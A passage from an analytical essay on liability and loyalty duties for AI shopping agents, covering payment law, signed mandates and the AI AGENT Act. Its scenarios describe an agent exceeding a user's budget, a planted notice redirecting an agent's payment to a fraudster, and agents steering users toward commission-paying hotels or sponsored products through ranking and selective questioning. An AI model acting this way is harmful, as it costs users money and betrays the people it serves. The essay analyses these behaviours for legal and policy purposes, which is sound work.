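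The 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases lets many shoppers undo an agent's mistake, but it does not apply to hotel rooms booked for particular dates. British law has similar gaps. Conventus Law's *UK*, a briefing on agentic payments, raises the questions of what rights users have to undo a payment that an AI system initiated and what happens when the agent does something nobody could have foreseen.

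### How American law treats the payment

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, govern debit cards and transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the loss can lose at most $50, and one who reports it later can lose at most $500. If an unauthorised transfer appears on a statement and the consumer doesn't report it within 60 days, the consumer can lose everything a thief takes after that.

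These caps do not cover transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds the consumer's permission. The consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, so a payment counts as authorised even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended.

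Arguing that software isn't a "person" doesn't help the guest. If the agent is the guest's tool, as the Ninth Circuit saw Perplexity's, then the guest initiated the transfer. If the agent provider initiated it, the guest had given the provider the means to do so.

But handing over credentials does not remove all protection. If a thief steals the guest's bank password from the agent provider and uses it to make a transfer, the guest never gave the thief access, and the commentary treats access obtained by fraud or robbery as unauthorised. The guest gives up protection against the agent's mistakes but keeps most of the protection against outsiders who use the stolen password themselves. That protection does not cover Case B, because the agent sent the money and the fraudster stole no password.

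The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cap a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. A payment is authorised if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that somebody may act for the cardholder. Goodwin thinks this broad standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual permission. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, regardless of who authorised the payment. This right makes a credit card considerably safer than a debit card for anyone who lets an agent pay.

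### How EU law treats the payment

Under the EU's current law, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, as Ashurst explains. The payment provider must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the card or other payment instrument was lost, stolen or misused, the payer bears at most €50 of the loss, unless they committed fraud or were grossly negligent. The provider must prove that the payer authorised the payment, and a record showing use of the card is not necessarily enough.

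Whether the payment was authorised then depends on what the guest consented to. Pinsent Masons propose checking first whether the user authorised the agent to act within certain limits, such as a £100 budget, and then whether each transaction stayed within them. On this test, the payment in case A is unauthorised. But PSD2 also requires the payer to give consent in the form agreed with the bank, and the guest told only the agent about the $250. If the bank received a correct instruction in the agreed form, it can plausibly say that it had consent to pay $1,200. In May, Freshfields (2026) found no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a preset spending limit.

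The EU also requires *strong customer authentication* for most electronic payments. The payer must prove their identity with two independent elements from three categories: something they know, something they possess and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* adds that the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee. It also raises the question of whether the bank is checking the consumer's identity or the agent's delegated authority when an agent pays.

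If the bank sends the amount to the guest's phone and waits for a fingerprint, the guest sees the $1,200 charge and can refuse it. EU law thus already requires a confirmation screen for many purchases, with exceptions such as payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier permission. The check may also be unavailable for the New York booking, because a hotel whose payment provider is outside the EU may not support it.

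Sharing a password with an agent creates another risk, because PSD2 requires customers to take reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe, and a bank might call it gross negligence to give them to an unlicensed agent. Licensed payment-initiation services, by contrast, have a right to start payments from a customer's account. Ashurst asks whether agent providers will need that licence once agents pay directly from bank accounts. A licence would make it hard for the bank to blame a customer for using the service, and would give the bank someone to recover any refund from.

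Another PSD2 rule might fit case A. When a payment runs through the merchant, as card payments do, the payer can claim a refund within eight weeks if the authorisation did not state the exact amount and the sum exceeded what the payer could reasonably have expected. If "authorisation" means the guest's original instruction, the rule fits case A almost perfectly. If it means the agent's submission of the $1,200 payment, the amount was exact and the rule doesn't apply.

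### The new Payment Services Regulation

A new regulation will replace most of these rules, but it is not yet law. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, and Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, notes that Parliament's second reading, signature and publication were still to come. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, the rules will apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication. Under the April text, as described in Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the regulation would apply 21 months after entry into force, and the rules on verifying payees would apply after 27 months. Consumers will not benefit before the middle of 2028.

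The most important change for case B concerns manipulated payments. TechRepublic's *EU Reaches Landmark Deal to Curb Online Payment Fraud* reports that if a fraudster initiates or manipulates a transaction, it will count as unauthorised and the payment provider will be liable for the full amount. A planted notice that redirects $480 to another account is manipulation in the ordinary sense, but it is less certain that it is manipulation in the legal sense, because the fraudster misled the agent before any transaction existed. Payment providers must also compare the payee's name with the account number and block the payment if they don't match. That check would stop the fraud in case B if the agent entered the hotel's name, but would miss it if the planted notice also supplied a new name.

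The regulation gives less detail on who recovers the money from whom. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the rules will extend to technical service providers and, in some cases, online platforms. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) count consumer-facing interfaces that collect payment information as technical services, as long as their providers never hold the money. An agent provider might therefore qualify as a technical service provider. It would then be liable for failing to support strong customer authentication, but only for direct financial damage up to the amount of the payment.

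Another recital excludes from payment regulation any payments made through a commercial agent that has an agreement to negotiate or conclude purchases for only the payer or only the payee. The drafters probably did not have software in mind, and they left further detail to guidelines from the European Banking Authority. A provider that buys on the guest's behalf might still claim the exclusion, but one that also acts for hotels should not get it.

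### Who pays in cases A and B

In case A, the hotel has charged the guest's card $1,200. An American guest is probably bound by the contract, so the hotel keeps the money. If the guest paid by debit card, the bank owes nothing because the guest gave the agent the means to pay. If the guest paid by credit card, they can dispute the charge, but the hotel will reply that it offered exactly the room the agent booked. The agent provider's terms probably exclude a claim against the provider, and product-liability law does not cover purely financial loss. Unless a court or a consumer authority steps in, the guest bears the whole $1,200 and can at best use a room that costs $700 more than they allowed.

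A European guest has two better arguments. The contract may fail because nobody acknowledged the obligation to pay, and the payment may be unauthorised because it exceeded the guest's consent. If the bank refunds the $1,200, it will want to recover the money from the agent provider, and it may have to sue if the provider has no licence and no contract with the bank.

In case B there is no contract with the real hotel, and the fraudster has disappeared with $480. The payment method then matters more than anyone's conduct.

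| Payment | Guest in the US | Guest in the EU today |
|---|---|---|
| A, debit card | Guest bears the loss | Bank refunds if the consent was limited to the budget; otherwise guest bears the loss |
| A, credit card | Guest bears the loss unless a dispute with the hotel succeeds | Same test as for a debit card |
| B, bank transfer | Guest bears the loss, because the agent had the means of access | Guest probably bears the loss after approving payee and amount; otherwise the bank may have to refund |
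| B, credit card | Card issuer should credit the guest, because nobody delivered a room | Same test as for a transfer, with the card network's own dispute rules as a second route |

A British guest may be better protected in case B. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, less an excess of up to £100. Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat agents similarly. The scheme would not cover a transfer to New York, and it requires that the customer was deceived, but in this case the fraudster deceived software.

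Credit-card holders in the UK also have Section 75 protection for items that cost between £100 and £30,000, according to Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert*. It makes the card issuer liable for the seller's breach of contract or misrepresentation. In case A, the hotel has neither breached its contract nor misrepresented anything. The agent provider may well have done one or the other, but its $20 monthly fee is below the £100 minimum.

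Banks know they may have to bear some of these losses. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a coalition of global banks fears the technology will outpace consumer protections and expose card details. The banks have an obvious interest in who is liable, but they have a point, because nothing in the table makes the agent provider pay first, even though the provider can prevent case A at the lowest cost.

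### What a signed mandate records

Much of this uncertainty comes from missing evidence. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone has auditable evidence of it. Several companies are building systems to provide that evidence. Google published one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies.

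AP2 uses *mandates*, which are cryptographically signed electronic statements. The version that Google first published has three kinds. A *cart mandate* covers a purchase that the user approves on the spot, and both the merchant and the user sign the exact items and price. An *intent mandate* covers a purchase that the agent will make later, when the user is absent. It describes what the user wants, and can name permitted merchants, require that the purchase be refundable and set an expiry date. A *payment mandate* shows the card network and the issuer that an agent is involved and whether the user was present.

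A signature of this kind shows that somebody with the user's key signed this exact text and that nobody has changed it since. This would help considerably with the New York booking. If the intent mandate contains "refundable" as a separate field, ordinary software can reject a non-refundable room however the model interprets the word, which resolves case D. The mandate also gives the issuer a record of the limits on the guest's consent, which issuers lack today.

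A signed mandate cannot show that the guest intended its terms. In AP2, the agent writes the description and the user confirms it. An agent that misread "under $250" as "under $650" would write the mistake into the mandate, and a hurried guest would sign it. The hotel, the bank and the agent provider would then have strong evidence that the guest had agreed to pay $600. Before mandates existed, the guest could at least point to the original request.

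The signature also does not show whether the guest read the text, whether they changed their mind before the agent acted, or whether the agent passed over a cheaper room, as in case C. A mandate for "a refundable hotel in Manhattan under $250" fits many bookings, including some the guest would hate. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* similarly describes the hard cases as those where the agent stays within a broad permission and the payment passes every authentication check, but the question remains whether the agent respected the substance of its authority.

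A court should therefore treat a mandate as strong evidence against companies that relied on it but exceeded it, and as weaker evidence against the consumer. Including the user's own words next to the agent's version could make the mandate fairer. Storing them costs almost nothing, and a judge could immediately see if the agent had changed $250 to $650.

### Building legal duties into protocols

Besides using protocols as evidence, Busch proposes "compliance by protocol", which would make information duties, consent and routes to dispute resolution mandatory elements of the technical standards through which agents and shops communicate. A message that lacked the cancellation terms would be invalid, and the order would not go through. Busch gives the example of a "withdrawal API", a standard message that would let an agent cancel a contract, much like the button that EU traders must now show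 to human customers.

This approach is attractive because compliance would be largely self-enforcing. An order fails if it lacks a field that the protocol requires, whereas an inspector checking 10,000 hotel websites has to look at each one. Small hotels would get compliance with the software they need anyway.

A protocol can require a hotel to fill in a field for its cancellation rule, but it can't verify that the entry is accurate. Private companies write these protocols, and they may define consent in whatever way produces the fewest abandoned purchases. A bad definition would spread at once to every shop that uses the protocol. Public authorities would therefore need a say in the definitions, but those negotiations would be slow and the software changes quickly.

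Busch accepts part of this and recommends that legislators first clarify how present law applies to agents and close the worst gaps, then translate the rules about screens into rules for protocols only once it is clearer which standards will prevail. The European Commission has set up an expert group, which includes Busch, to draft model contract terms for AI contracting, drawing partly on the UNCITRAL text. These terms would help parties who choose to use them but would not bind a provider that prefers its own.

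### Four duties for agent providers

A baseline for authorisation could consist of four duties. Each needs a more exact definition than the words suggest.

The provider would have to let the user set a spending limit per purchase and per period, including taxes and compulsory fees, and enforce both limits outside the model. It should also pass the limit to the card issuer wherever the payment system allows. If only the agent provider knows the limit, the bank can still say that it had consent for a $1,200 charge that exceeds it. Attaching the limit to the card token avoids that dispute because the issuer would decline the charge. TechRepublic reports that the new EU regulation will expand spending limits and blocking tools, but those duties fall on payment providers, not agent providers.

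*Confirmation above a threshold.* Busch suggests "circuit-breakers" that require a human to confirm again when a purchase is above a certain value or involves certain kinds of product. A threshold for single purchases is easy to evade, because ten payments of $190 can pass under a $200 limit. EU payment law addresses this for small remote payments by letting a bank skip strong authentication below €30 only until the unchecked payments reach €100 in total or five in a row. The same rule could apply to agents, with higher amounts. The consumer should also confirm the first payment to any new recipient, whatever its size, because the fraud in case B depends on such a payment.

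Under Regulation E, a consumer who has given someone their card or code is liable for that person's transfers until the bank is told they are no longer authorised. Deleting an agent's app doesn't notify the bank. The duty to provide instant revocation should therefore require a single command that, within seconds, stops tasks in progress, cancels the agent's payment tokens and notifies the bank. The command should also apply to any other agent to which the first has passed work. It can't recall a payment that has already gone through, but it can prevent another wrong booking.

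Users should be able to read a record of each purchase that contains the original request, the limits as the software stored them, the payee, the price and terms at the time of purchase, any approval, and the model version. They should receive it automatically with the purchase confirmation. A draft US bill from Senator Mark Warner would require real-time records of an agent's actions, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*. If a user disputes a payment, the bank usually has to prove that the user authorised it, but the agent provider holds the best evidence and is not a party to the dispute. Because these records reveal where people travel and what they buy, the duty to keep them should also include a deletion date.

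The four duties do not determine who pays when they fail to prevent a loss. Legislators could also require the agent provider to bear any loss above a limit that the user set, just as US law makes card issuers bear most of the loss from a stolen card. The provider would only have to enforce the limit rather than predict every mistake, and the user would not have to prove why the software exceeded it.

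### When confirmation becomes a reflex

The most serious objection to requiring agents to ask for confirmation is that people who are asked before every purchase stop looking and press "approve". The requirement then protects nobody and worsens the consumer's legal position, because an approved payment counts as authorised.

There is good evidence for the reflex. In an experiment published in 2010, Böhme and Köpsell showed about 80,000 users of a privacy tool different versions of a consent request. The more the request resembled an ordinary licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, presumably because years of such agreements had trained them to. Attackers exploit this habit. In 2022 an intruder got into Uber's systems by sending a contractor repeated login requests until the contractor approved one. A hostile web page might wear down an agent's user in much the same way.

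But people do heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser security warnings in 2013. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of the warnings on insecure connections, while Firefox users clicked through only 33%. For malware and phishing warnings, the rate was below a quarter in both browsers. Design and rarity seem to make a large difference, though a warning that blocks a website differs from a question about a purchase the user requested.

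Asking the user to confirm only purchases above a price threshold can prevent more loss than asking about every purchase. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent makes 200 purchases a year, 190 at $20 and ten at $400, and that 1% of each group go wrong and lose the full price. The expected loss is $38 on the small purchases and $40 on the large ones, or $78 in total. If the agent asks about all 200 and the user, tired of the questions, catches 30% of the errors, confirmation saves about $23. If it asks only about the ten large purchases and the user catches 80% of the errors, confirmation saves $32 with a twentieth of the interruptions. Asking every time would save more only if the user still caught more than about 41% of the errors.

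A harder objection to answer is that asking users to confirm purchases gives them back the chore they delegated. Providers should therefore rely first on software to enforce the limits it can check, and ask the user only about what remains, such as an unfamiliar payee or a request the agent could not satisfy.

The law could also count a tap as consent, and shift the loss to the user, only if the screen showed the user's own words beside the offer: "You asked for a refundable room under $250 a night. This one costs $600 and is non-refundable." A user who approves after seeing that comparison has knowingly accepted the difference. A provider that can produce the comparison can usually also stop the booking, so few users would need to see the screen.

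## Loyalty to the user and hidden conflicts of interest

Spending limits, confirmation screens and signed mandates all check a purchase against what the user asked for. In case C, the $245 room passes all these checks, even though the agent chose it over an equal room at $190 because of a commission. The law needs a duty that covers the provider's reasons for a choice as well as the result in order to treat this as a wrong.

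### Obedience, care and loyalty

Someone who acts for another person can owe them several duties. *Obedience* means following their instructions. *Care* means doing the task with reasonable competence. *Loyalty* means acting in their interest and not profiting at their expense.

The agent in case A was disobedient but not disloyal, since only a hotel that had no part in the mistake gained from it. In case C the agent obeyed, because $245 is under the $250 limit. A duty of care comes closer to covering the problem, since a good travel agent would usually notice a cheaper room of the same quality. But competent people miss bargains too, so any standard of care has to tolerate some misses, and a guest who sees only the booking cannot tell whether the agent overlooked the cheaper room or suppressed it. The provider could even argue that its software was highly competent, because it found both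 rooms, compared them correctly and chose the one its makers wanted.

Unlike a claim for carelessness, which compensates a loss, a claim for disloyalty can also take away a gain. Suppose both rooms cost $245 and only one hotel pays a commission. The guest has lost nothing. But under American agency law, someone who acts for another person generally needs that person's consent to take a material benefit from the other side, and a court can make them hand over a benefit taken without it.

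Under that law, an agent must be a person or company, not software, so the guest would have to show that the provider was acting as the guest's representative and not merely selling a program. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court considered a similar question in the cases of three people who had borrowed money through car dealers that received commissions from the lenders. The court held that the dealers owed the borrowers no duty of loyalty because the dealers were obviously pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One borrower still won under consumer-credit law, partly because the undisclosed commission made up 55% of the total charge for credit.

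An agent inside a marketplace resembles a car dealer. An independent agent that promises to find "the best hotel for you" and sells nothing itself is more like a broker, who often does owe a duty of loyalty. Courts could go either way on many products between the two, so legislators have good reason to settle the question by statute.

### How providers earn money from agents

When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee on completed purchases and that the fee would not influence product results. It also said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would rank them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. A merchant that paid the fee could therefore rank above one that did not, even if the fee itself played no part in the ranking. OpenAI has since moved checkout into other companies' apps. In January 2026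 it announced a test of advertising for some US users, promising to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers.

The same month, Google announced an advertising pilot that lets retailers offer a discount to people shopping in its AI search. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in February that Claude would carry no advertising or paid product placements, pointing to its income from subscriptions and business contracts. Perplexity's executives told reporters that month that the company was moving away from its experiments with advertising because ads could make users distrust its answers.

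How a provider charges can matter as much as whom it charges. Suppose the hotel in case C pays a 15% commission. The provider then earns $73.50 on a $490 stay that costs the guest $110 more than the cheaper room. A guest who knew this would save $30 by paying the provider $80 to choose the cheaper room, and the provider would also earn more.

Charging every hotel the same percentage doesn't remove the conflict. At 10%, the provider earns $49 on the expensive room and $38 on the cheap one, so it still earns $11 more when the guest spends $110 more. A flat fee of $20 per booking gives the provider no reason to prefer either hotel, but it still rewards booking when the best advice is to wait. A subscription avoids both problems, but it excludes people who cannot or will not pay for an agent, and a provider could charge for a subscription and still take commissions.

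### How agents choose when nobody pays them

An agent can pick a worse offer even when no one earns a commission. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studied how agents choose in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, in categories from toothpaste to washing machines. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, then asked an agent to buy something suitable for a typical person. Because the changes were random, differences in the agent's choices show the effect of each one.

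| Change to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add the shop's "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents slightly penalized products labelled as ads and strongly favored those the shop endorsed. This is reassuring about labelled ads but worrying about marketplaces, because they decide which products to endorse.

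All three models also favoured products in the top row, but they preferred different columns. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving from the bottom row to the top helped a product more than the endorsement did, while with Gemini 2.5 Flash it helped much less. The researchers' statistical model gives each product a score, and the agent's chance of choosing it is proportional to *e* raised to that score. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, and the score falls by 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price.

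In case C, the $245 room costs 29% more than the $190 room, which lowers its score by about 0.41. If it were in the top row with the cheaper room directly below, its score would still be 0.81 higher, and Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it about 2.3 times as often as the cheaper room. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave more weight to price and less to position, would choose it only 0.8 times as often. These figures are only illustrative because nobody tested hotels, but they show that a guest could suffer the loss in case C without any hidden payment.

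The newest models in the study almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand. They did worse when they had to identify the better offer themselves. When one of several otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. Telling agents to ignore a product's position barely helped. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by endorsements, but some position bias remained.

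Sellers can exploit such habits. The researchers had a second AI rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The new description made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product category and model, but in one it raised the product's share of purchases by 23.6 percentage points. A routine update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched the model's preference from the bottom row to the top one, so a hotel could gain or lose bookings overnight even if its rooms hadn't changed.

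*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, used invented data on Mexican restaurants and building contractors to simulate a market in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. The customers' agents could search, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search function worked ideally, and their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A hotel with fast software could therefore win a booking over a better hotel that replied a few seconds later.

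Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact percentages are out of date. Work in 2026 has looked more closely at paid influence. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, in which an AI tried to persuade people to choose e-books that the researchers had randomly designated as sponsored. Many more people chose the sponsored books after talking with the AI than after seeing them placed in ordinary search results. But when participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The evidence that the conversations left people worse off is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they changed what people chose.

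### Telling steering from bias

A model that favours the top row has a *bias*, which its provider may not have wanted or even noticed. Bias falls under the duty of care and calls for better engineering. A provider that favours hotels because they pay it is *steering*, which breaches the duty of loyalty. The guest gets the same $245 room in either case, so to tell steering from bias, an investigator has to change the payments and see whether the choices change.

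Suppose an investigator gives an agent the same 1,000 requests twice, and hotels X and Y are equally good for every request. The agent chooses X 70% of the time when only X pays a commission, and 40% of the time when only Y pays and everything else stays the same. The change in who pays accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points. If the agent had chosen X 70% of the time in both runs, its bias towards X would have nothing to do with the commission. Outsiders usually cannot run this test because it requires control over the provider's record of who pays, so a supervisor would need legal power to demand it.

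Reading the agent's instructions would be easier, but it could miss the steering. A provider that knows its model favours the top of a list can put the paying hotels first and tell the model to "choose the best room". *Selective Elicitation* describes a subtler method, in which the agent influences the choice through the questions it asks. If the hotel paying commission has a pool, the agent might ask whether the guest would enjoy one and never ask whether they would like to save $110. The paper tests this on simulated users, so it cannot show how often real people would be swayed. But both methods show why a rule against steering should cover any effect of payment on the choice, even if the provider never told the agent to prefer whoever pays.

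Bias can also become disloyalty. If a provider earns a percentage of each booking, discovers that its model favours expensive rooms and decides not to fix the fault, it is profiting from that fault at its users' expense.

### Investment advisers and comparison sites

Existing law offers a strict model and a lighter one. The strict model is the fiduciary duty that US investment advisers owe their clients, a legal duty of care and loyalty to someone who relies on them. The Supreme Court recognised this duty in 1963 under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2019 interpretation, an adviser must serve the client's best interest and must either eliminate each conflict or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

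Comparison sites face less strict rules. The EU prohibits traders from hiding that someone has paid for a higher place in search results, and the UK has a similar ban. In 2019, six hotel-booking sites, including Booking.com and Expedia, promised the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that they would tell users when commissions affected the ranking, but they could still rank hotels that way.

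| Rule | Could the provider in case C take the commission? | What would the guest learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison site, EU and UK | Yes | That payment affects the ranking |
| Investment adviser, US | Only with informed consent, and the choice must still serve the client | The nature of the conflict, in enough detail to decide |
| Investment adviser, UK | No, since the UK has banned commissions from product providers on new retail investment advice since the end of 2012 | Nothing about commission, because there is none |

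Disclosure works better for a comparison site than for an agent. A site shows a list, so a guest who distrusts the first result can scroll down and find the room at $190, whereas an agent may show only one room.

Even a list of options can mislead users if payments affect its order. Trivago, a hotel comparison site, told Australians it would help them find the cheapest rates. An Australian court found in 2020 that its ranking gave great weight to how much booking sites paid per click, and that the most prominent offer was not the cheapest in about two-thirds of listings. In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. The regulator won because Trivago had made a promise about price, and a more cautious agent provider could avoid making one.

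Disclosure can also make advice worse. In an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their conflict, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough and ended up with less money. Although software has no conscience, disclosure could similarly ease the consciences of the managers who decide how much a commission may influence it.

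The British ban goes furthest. A 2014 review for the UK's financial regulator found that sales fell after the ban for products that had paid high commissions. Critics blame the ban for making advice too expensive for people with small savings. A ban on commissions for shopping agents could similarly end some free services. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act lies between these models. It would let an agent provider take commissions but require the agent to disclose the conflict and ask for confirmation.

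### The AI AGENT Act

The most detailed American proposal for a duty of loyalty is the AI AGENT Act (Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act). Senator Mark Warner's office released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026, and Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July without co-sponsors. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* shows that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

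The introduced bill, S. 5051, appears to differ little from the June draft. Both are 25 pages long and cite the same federal statutes, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same main provisions in the bill. The standard for using personal data may have changed. The draft allows agents to use such data as "reasonably necessary" for the service, while *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner's office published with the bill, uses the phrase "strictly necessary".

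The bill covers what it calls *custodial user agents*, software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. The June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* from Senator Mark Warner's office gives such an agent six duties:

- It must take reasonable steps to protect the privacy and security of the user's data.
- It may not act in a way that benefits itself to the user's detriment, causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or departs from the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
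- It may use the data only as reasonably necessary for the service, and never for advertising, behavioural profiling, sale or other secondary commercial purposes.
- It must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position.
- It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, except for records that the user has told it to delete.
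- It may pass its authority to another company or AI system only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the recipient must accept the same duties.

The second duty should cover case C, although it is carelessly worded. It forbids actions that benefit the "custodial user agent", which the bill defines as software, but the commission benefits the provider. A court would probably read the phrase to include the provider, because software cannot benefit from money. The words "reasonable expectations" could also cover the case, since few guests expect an agent to pass over a cheaper room of equal quality so that its provider can earn a fee.

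The bill does not ban every commission. Its text says only that providers may charge users a fee, but the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Senator Mark Warner's office also accepts contextual advertising and potentially even affiliate links, as long as the agent does not put its own interests above the consumer's. If two hotel rooms cost the same, the provider could apparently take a commission on one of them. Advertising is harder to reconcile with the text, because showing someone a hotel advertisement when they ask for a hotel arguably uses their data for advertising, which the third duty forbids.

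Users cannot waive any of these duties by contract or any other form of consent. This makes the duties a baseline standard, but it could cause trouble when they conflict. Suppose a guest knowingly tells the agent to save $40 by booking a non-refundable room. The agent must follow the instruction, but it must also avoid foreseeable harm, and the guest cannot waive that second duty. A sensible court would not count a small, knowingly accepted risk as the kind of harm the bill means, but the bill does not explicitly exclude it.

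### Registration, access and penalties

Agent providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the platforms' special interfaces. The FTC could let them register by self-certifying their compliance, but the FTC or a recognised certification body would have to evaluate each registration within 180 days. If a provider breached its duties, the FTC could remove it from the register.

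Certification in good standing would create a *rebuttable presumption* of compliance, meaning the FTC would have to treat the agent as compliant unless the evidence showed otherwise. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform, but one with three equally large customers would meet that requirement and still depend entirely on the industry it certifies. The presumption would be most troublesome in case C, because a certifier that checks only security and record-keeping could easily miss a ranking that favours paying hotels.

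In return for accepting the duties, agents would gain access to any consumer platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Those platforms would have to offer interfaces on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and give competing agents access equivalent to what their own agents get. They could charge for unusually heavy use and refuse an agent on security grounds, but they would have to report each refusal, which the agent provider could appeal to the FTC. Access matters for loyalty because customers of a marketplace that admits only its own agent cannot choose one with no stake in what they buy. According to DLA Piper (2026), the idea builds on a competition bill that Warner first introduced in 2019.

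A violation would count as a breach of an FTC rule, and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. In 2025 the maximum penalty was about $53,000 per violation, so hiding a commission from 10,000 guests could in theory cost a provider about $530 million. Courts usually set penalties far below the maximum. The FTC must also show that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule, which is easier for a secret commission than for the faulty update in case D.

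### What the bill leaves out

The bill's largest omission is a rule for who pays for an agent's mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill does not divide such a loss among the consumer, the seller, the platform and the agent provider, or determine when an agent's action binds its user. It does require federal agencies to study harm from agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes, but only harm to businesses and the government.

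Users could complain to the FTC, but the June text gives them no right to sue. They might still recover money indirectly, because when a company breaks an FTC rule, the agency can ask a court to order refunds without proving that the company was dishonest. It usually can't do that for a first breach of the general ban on unfair practices. The guest in case C would have to wait for the FTC to sue.

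The bill mostly does not cover a model provider that offers no agent of its own. The agent duties apply to whoever "operates or offers" an agent, and the platform duties apply to consumer-facing services, so neither set covers a company that only sells model access to developers. The sixth duty might still apply to it. If a travel app lets another company's hosted model choose the hotel, the app has arguably passed the user's authority to an AI system operated by that company, which would then have to accept all six duties. The drafters may not have intended this, since it would affect almost every small agent provider, but the text does not distinguish between handing over a decision and buying a component.

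The bill would also miss some agents that consumers already use. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not address agents that control the user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user. Such an agent does not need the special interface, so its provider might never have to register. An agent that deals only with small hotels' websites would fall outside the definition.

Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* argues that the draft depends on some things that did not yet exist, such as privacy and security protections when agents deal with platforms. The bill gives NIST 180 days from enactment to identify or write the technical standards, a short time for standards that every large platform would have to support.

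### Whether companies can be loyal

The modern case for these duties comes largely from the American legal scholar Jack Balkin, who argued in a 2016 article that some online companies should be "information fiduciaries". Doctors and lawyers owe special duties because their clients depend on their expertise, tell them sensitive things and cannot easily check their work. Balkin thought that people depend on some digital companies in much the same way. The argument suits a shopping agent better than the social networks that Balkin's critics had in mind, because the user also gives the agent power to spend money, and the law has long required loyalty from people who hold that kind of power.

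Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab are developing the idea in a joint project called Loyal Agents. It combines legal work with technical methods for building and testing agents that put their users first. The testing may be the most useful part, because a duty of loyalty is hard to enforce if nobody can measure whether an agent meets it.

Lina Khan and David Pozen gave the best-known reply to Balkin in 2019, before Khan became chair of the FTC. They pointed out that the directors of a typical American company already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If the company makes money by selling users' attention to advertisers, its shareholders benefit from conduct that harms its users, so its directors cannot be loyal to both. Khan and Pozen feared that courts would resolve the conflict by requiring very little of the company, and that legislators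 would then feel less pressure to change its business model or break up its market power.

Balkin answered that directors have no duty to make their company break the law. Once a statute requires loyalty to users, shareholders are entitled only to the profits that remain after the company complies. This is legally correct, but weak enforcement remains a concern because a company will still look for the least demanding interpretation of its duty.

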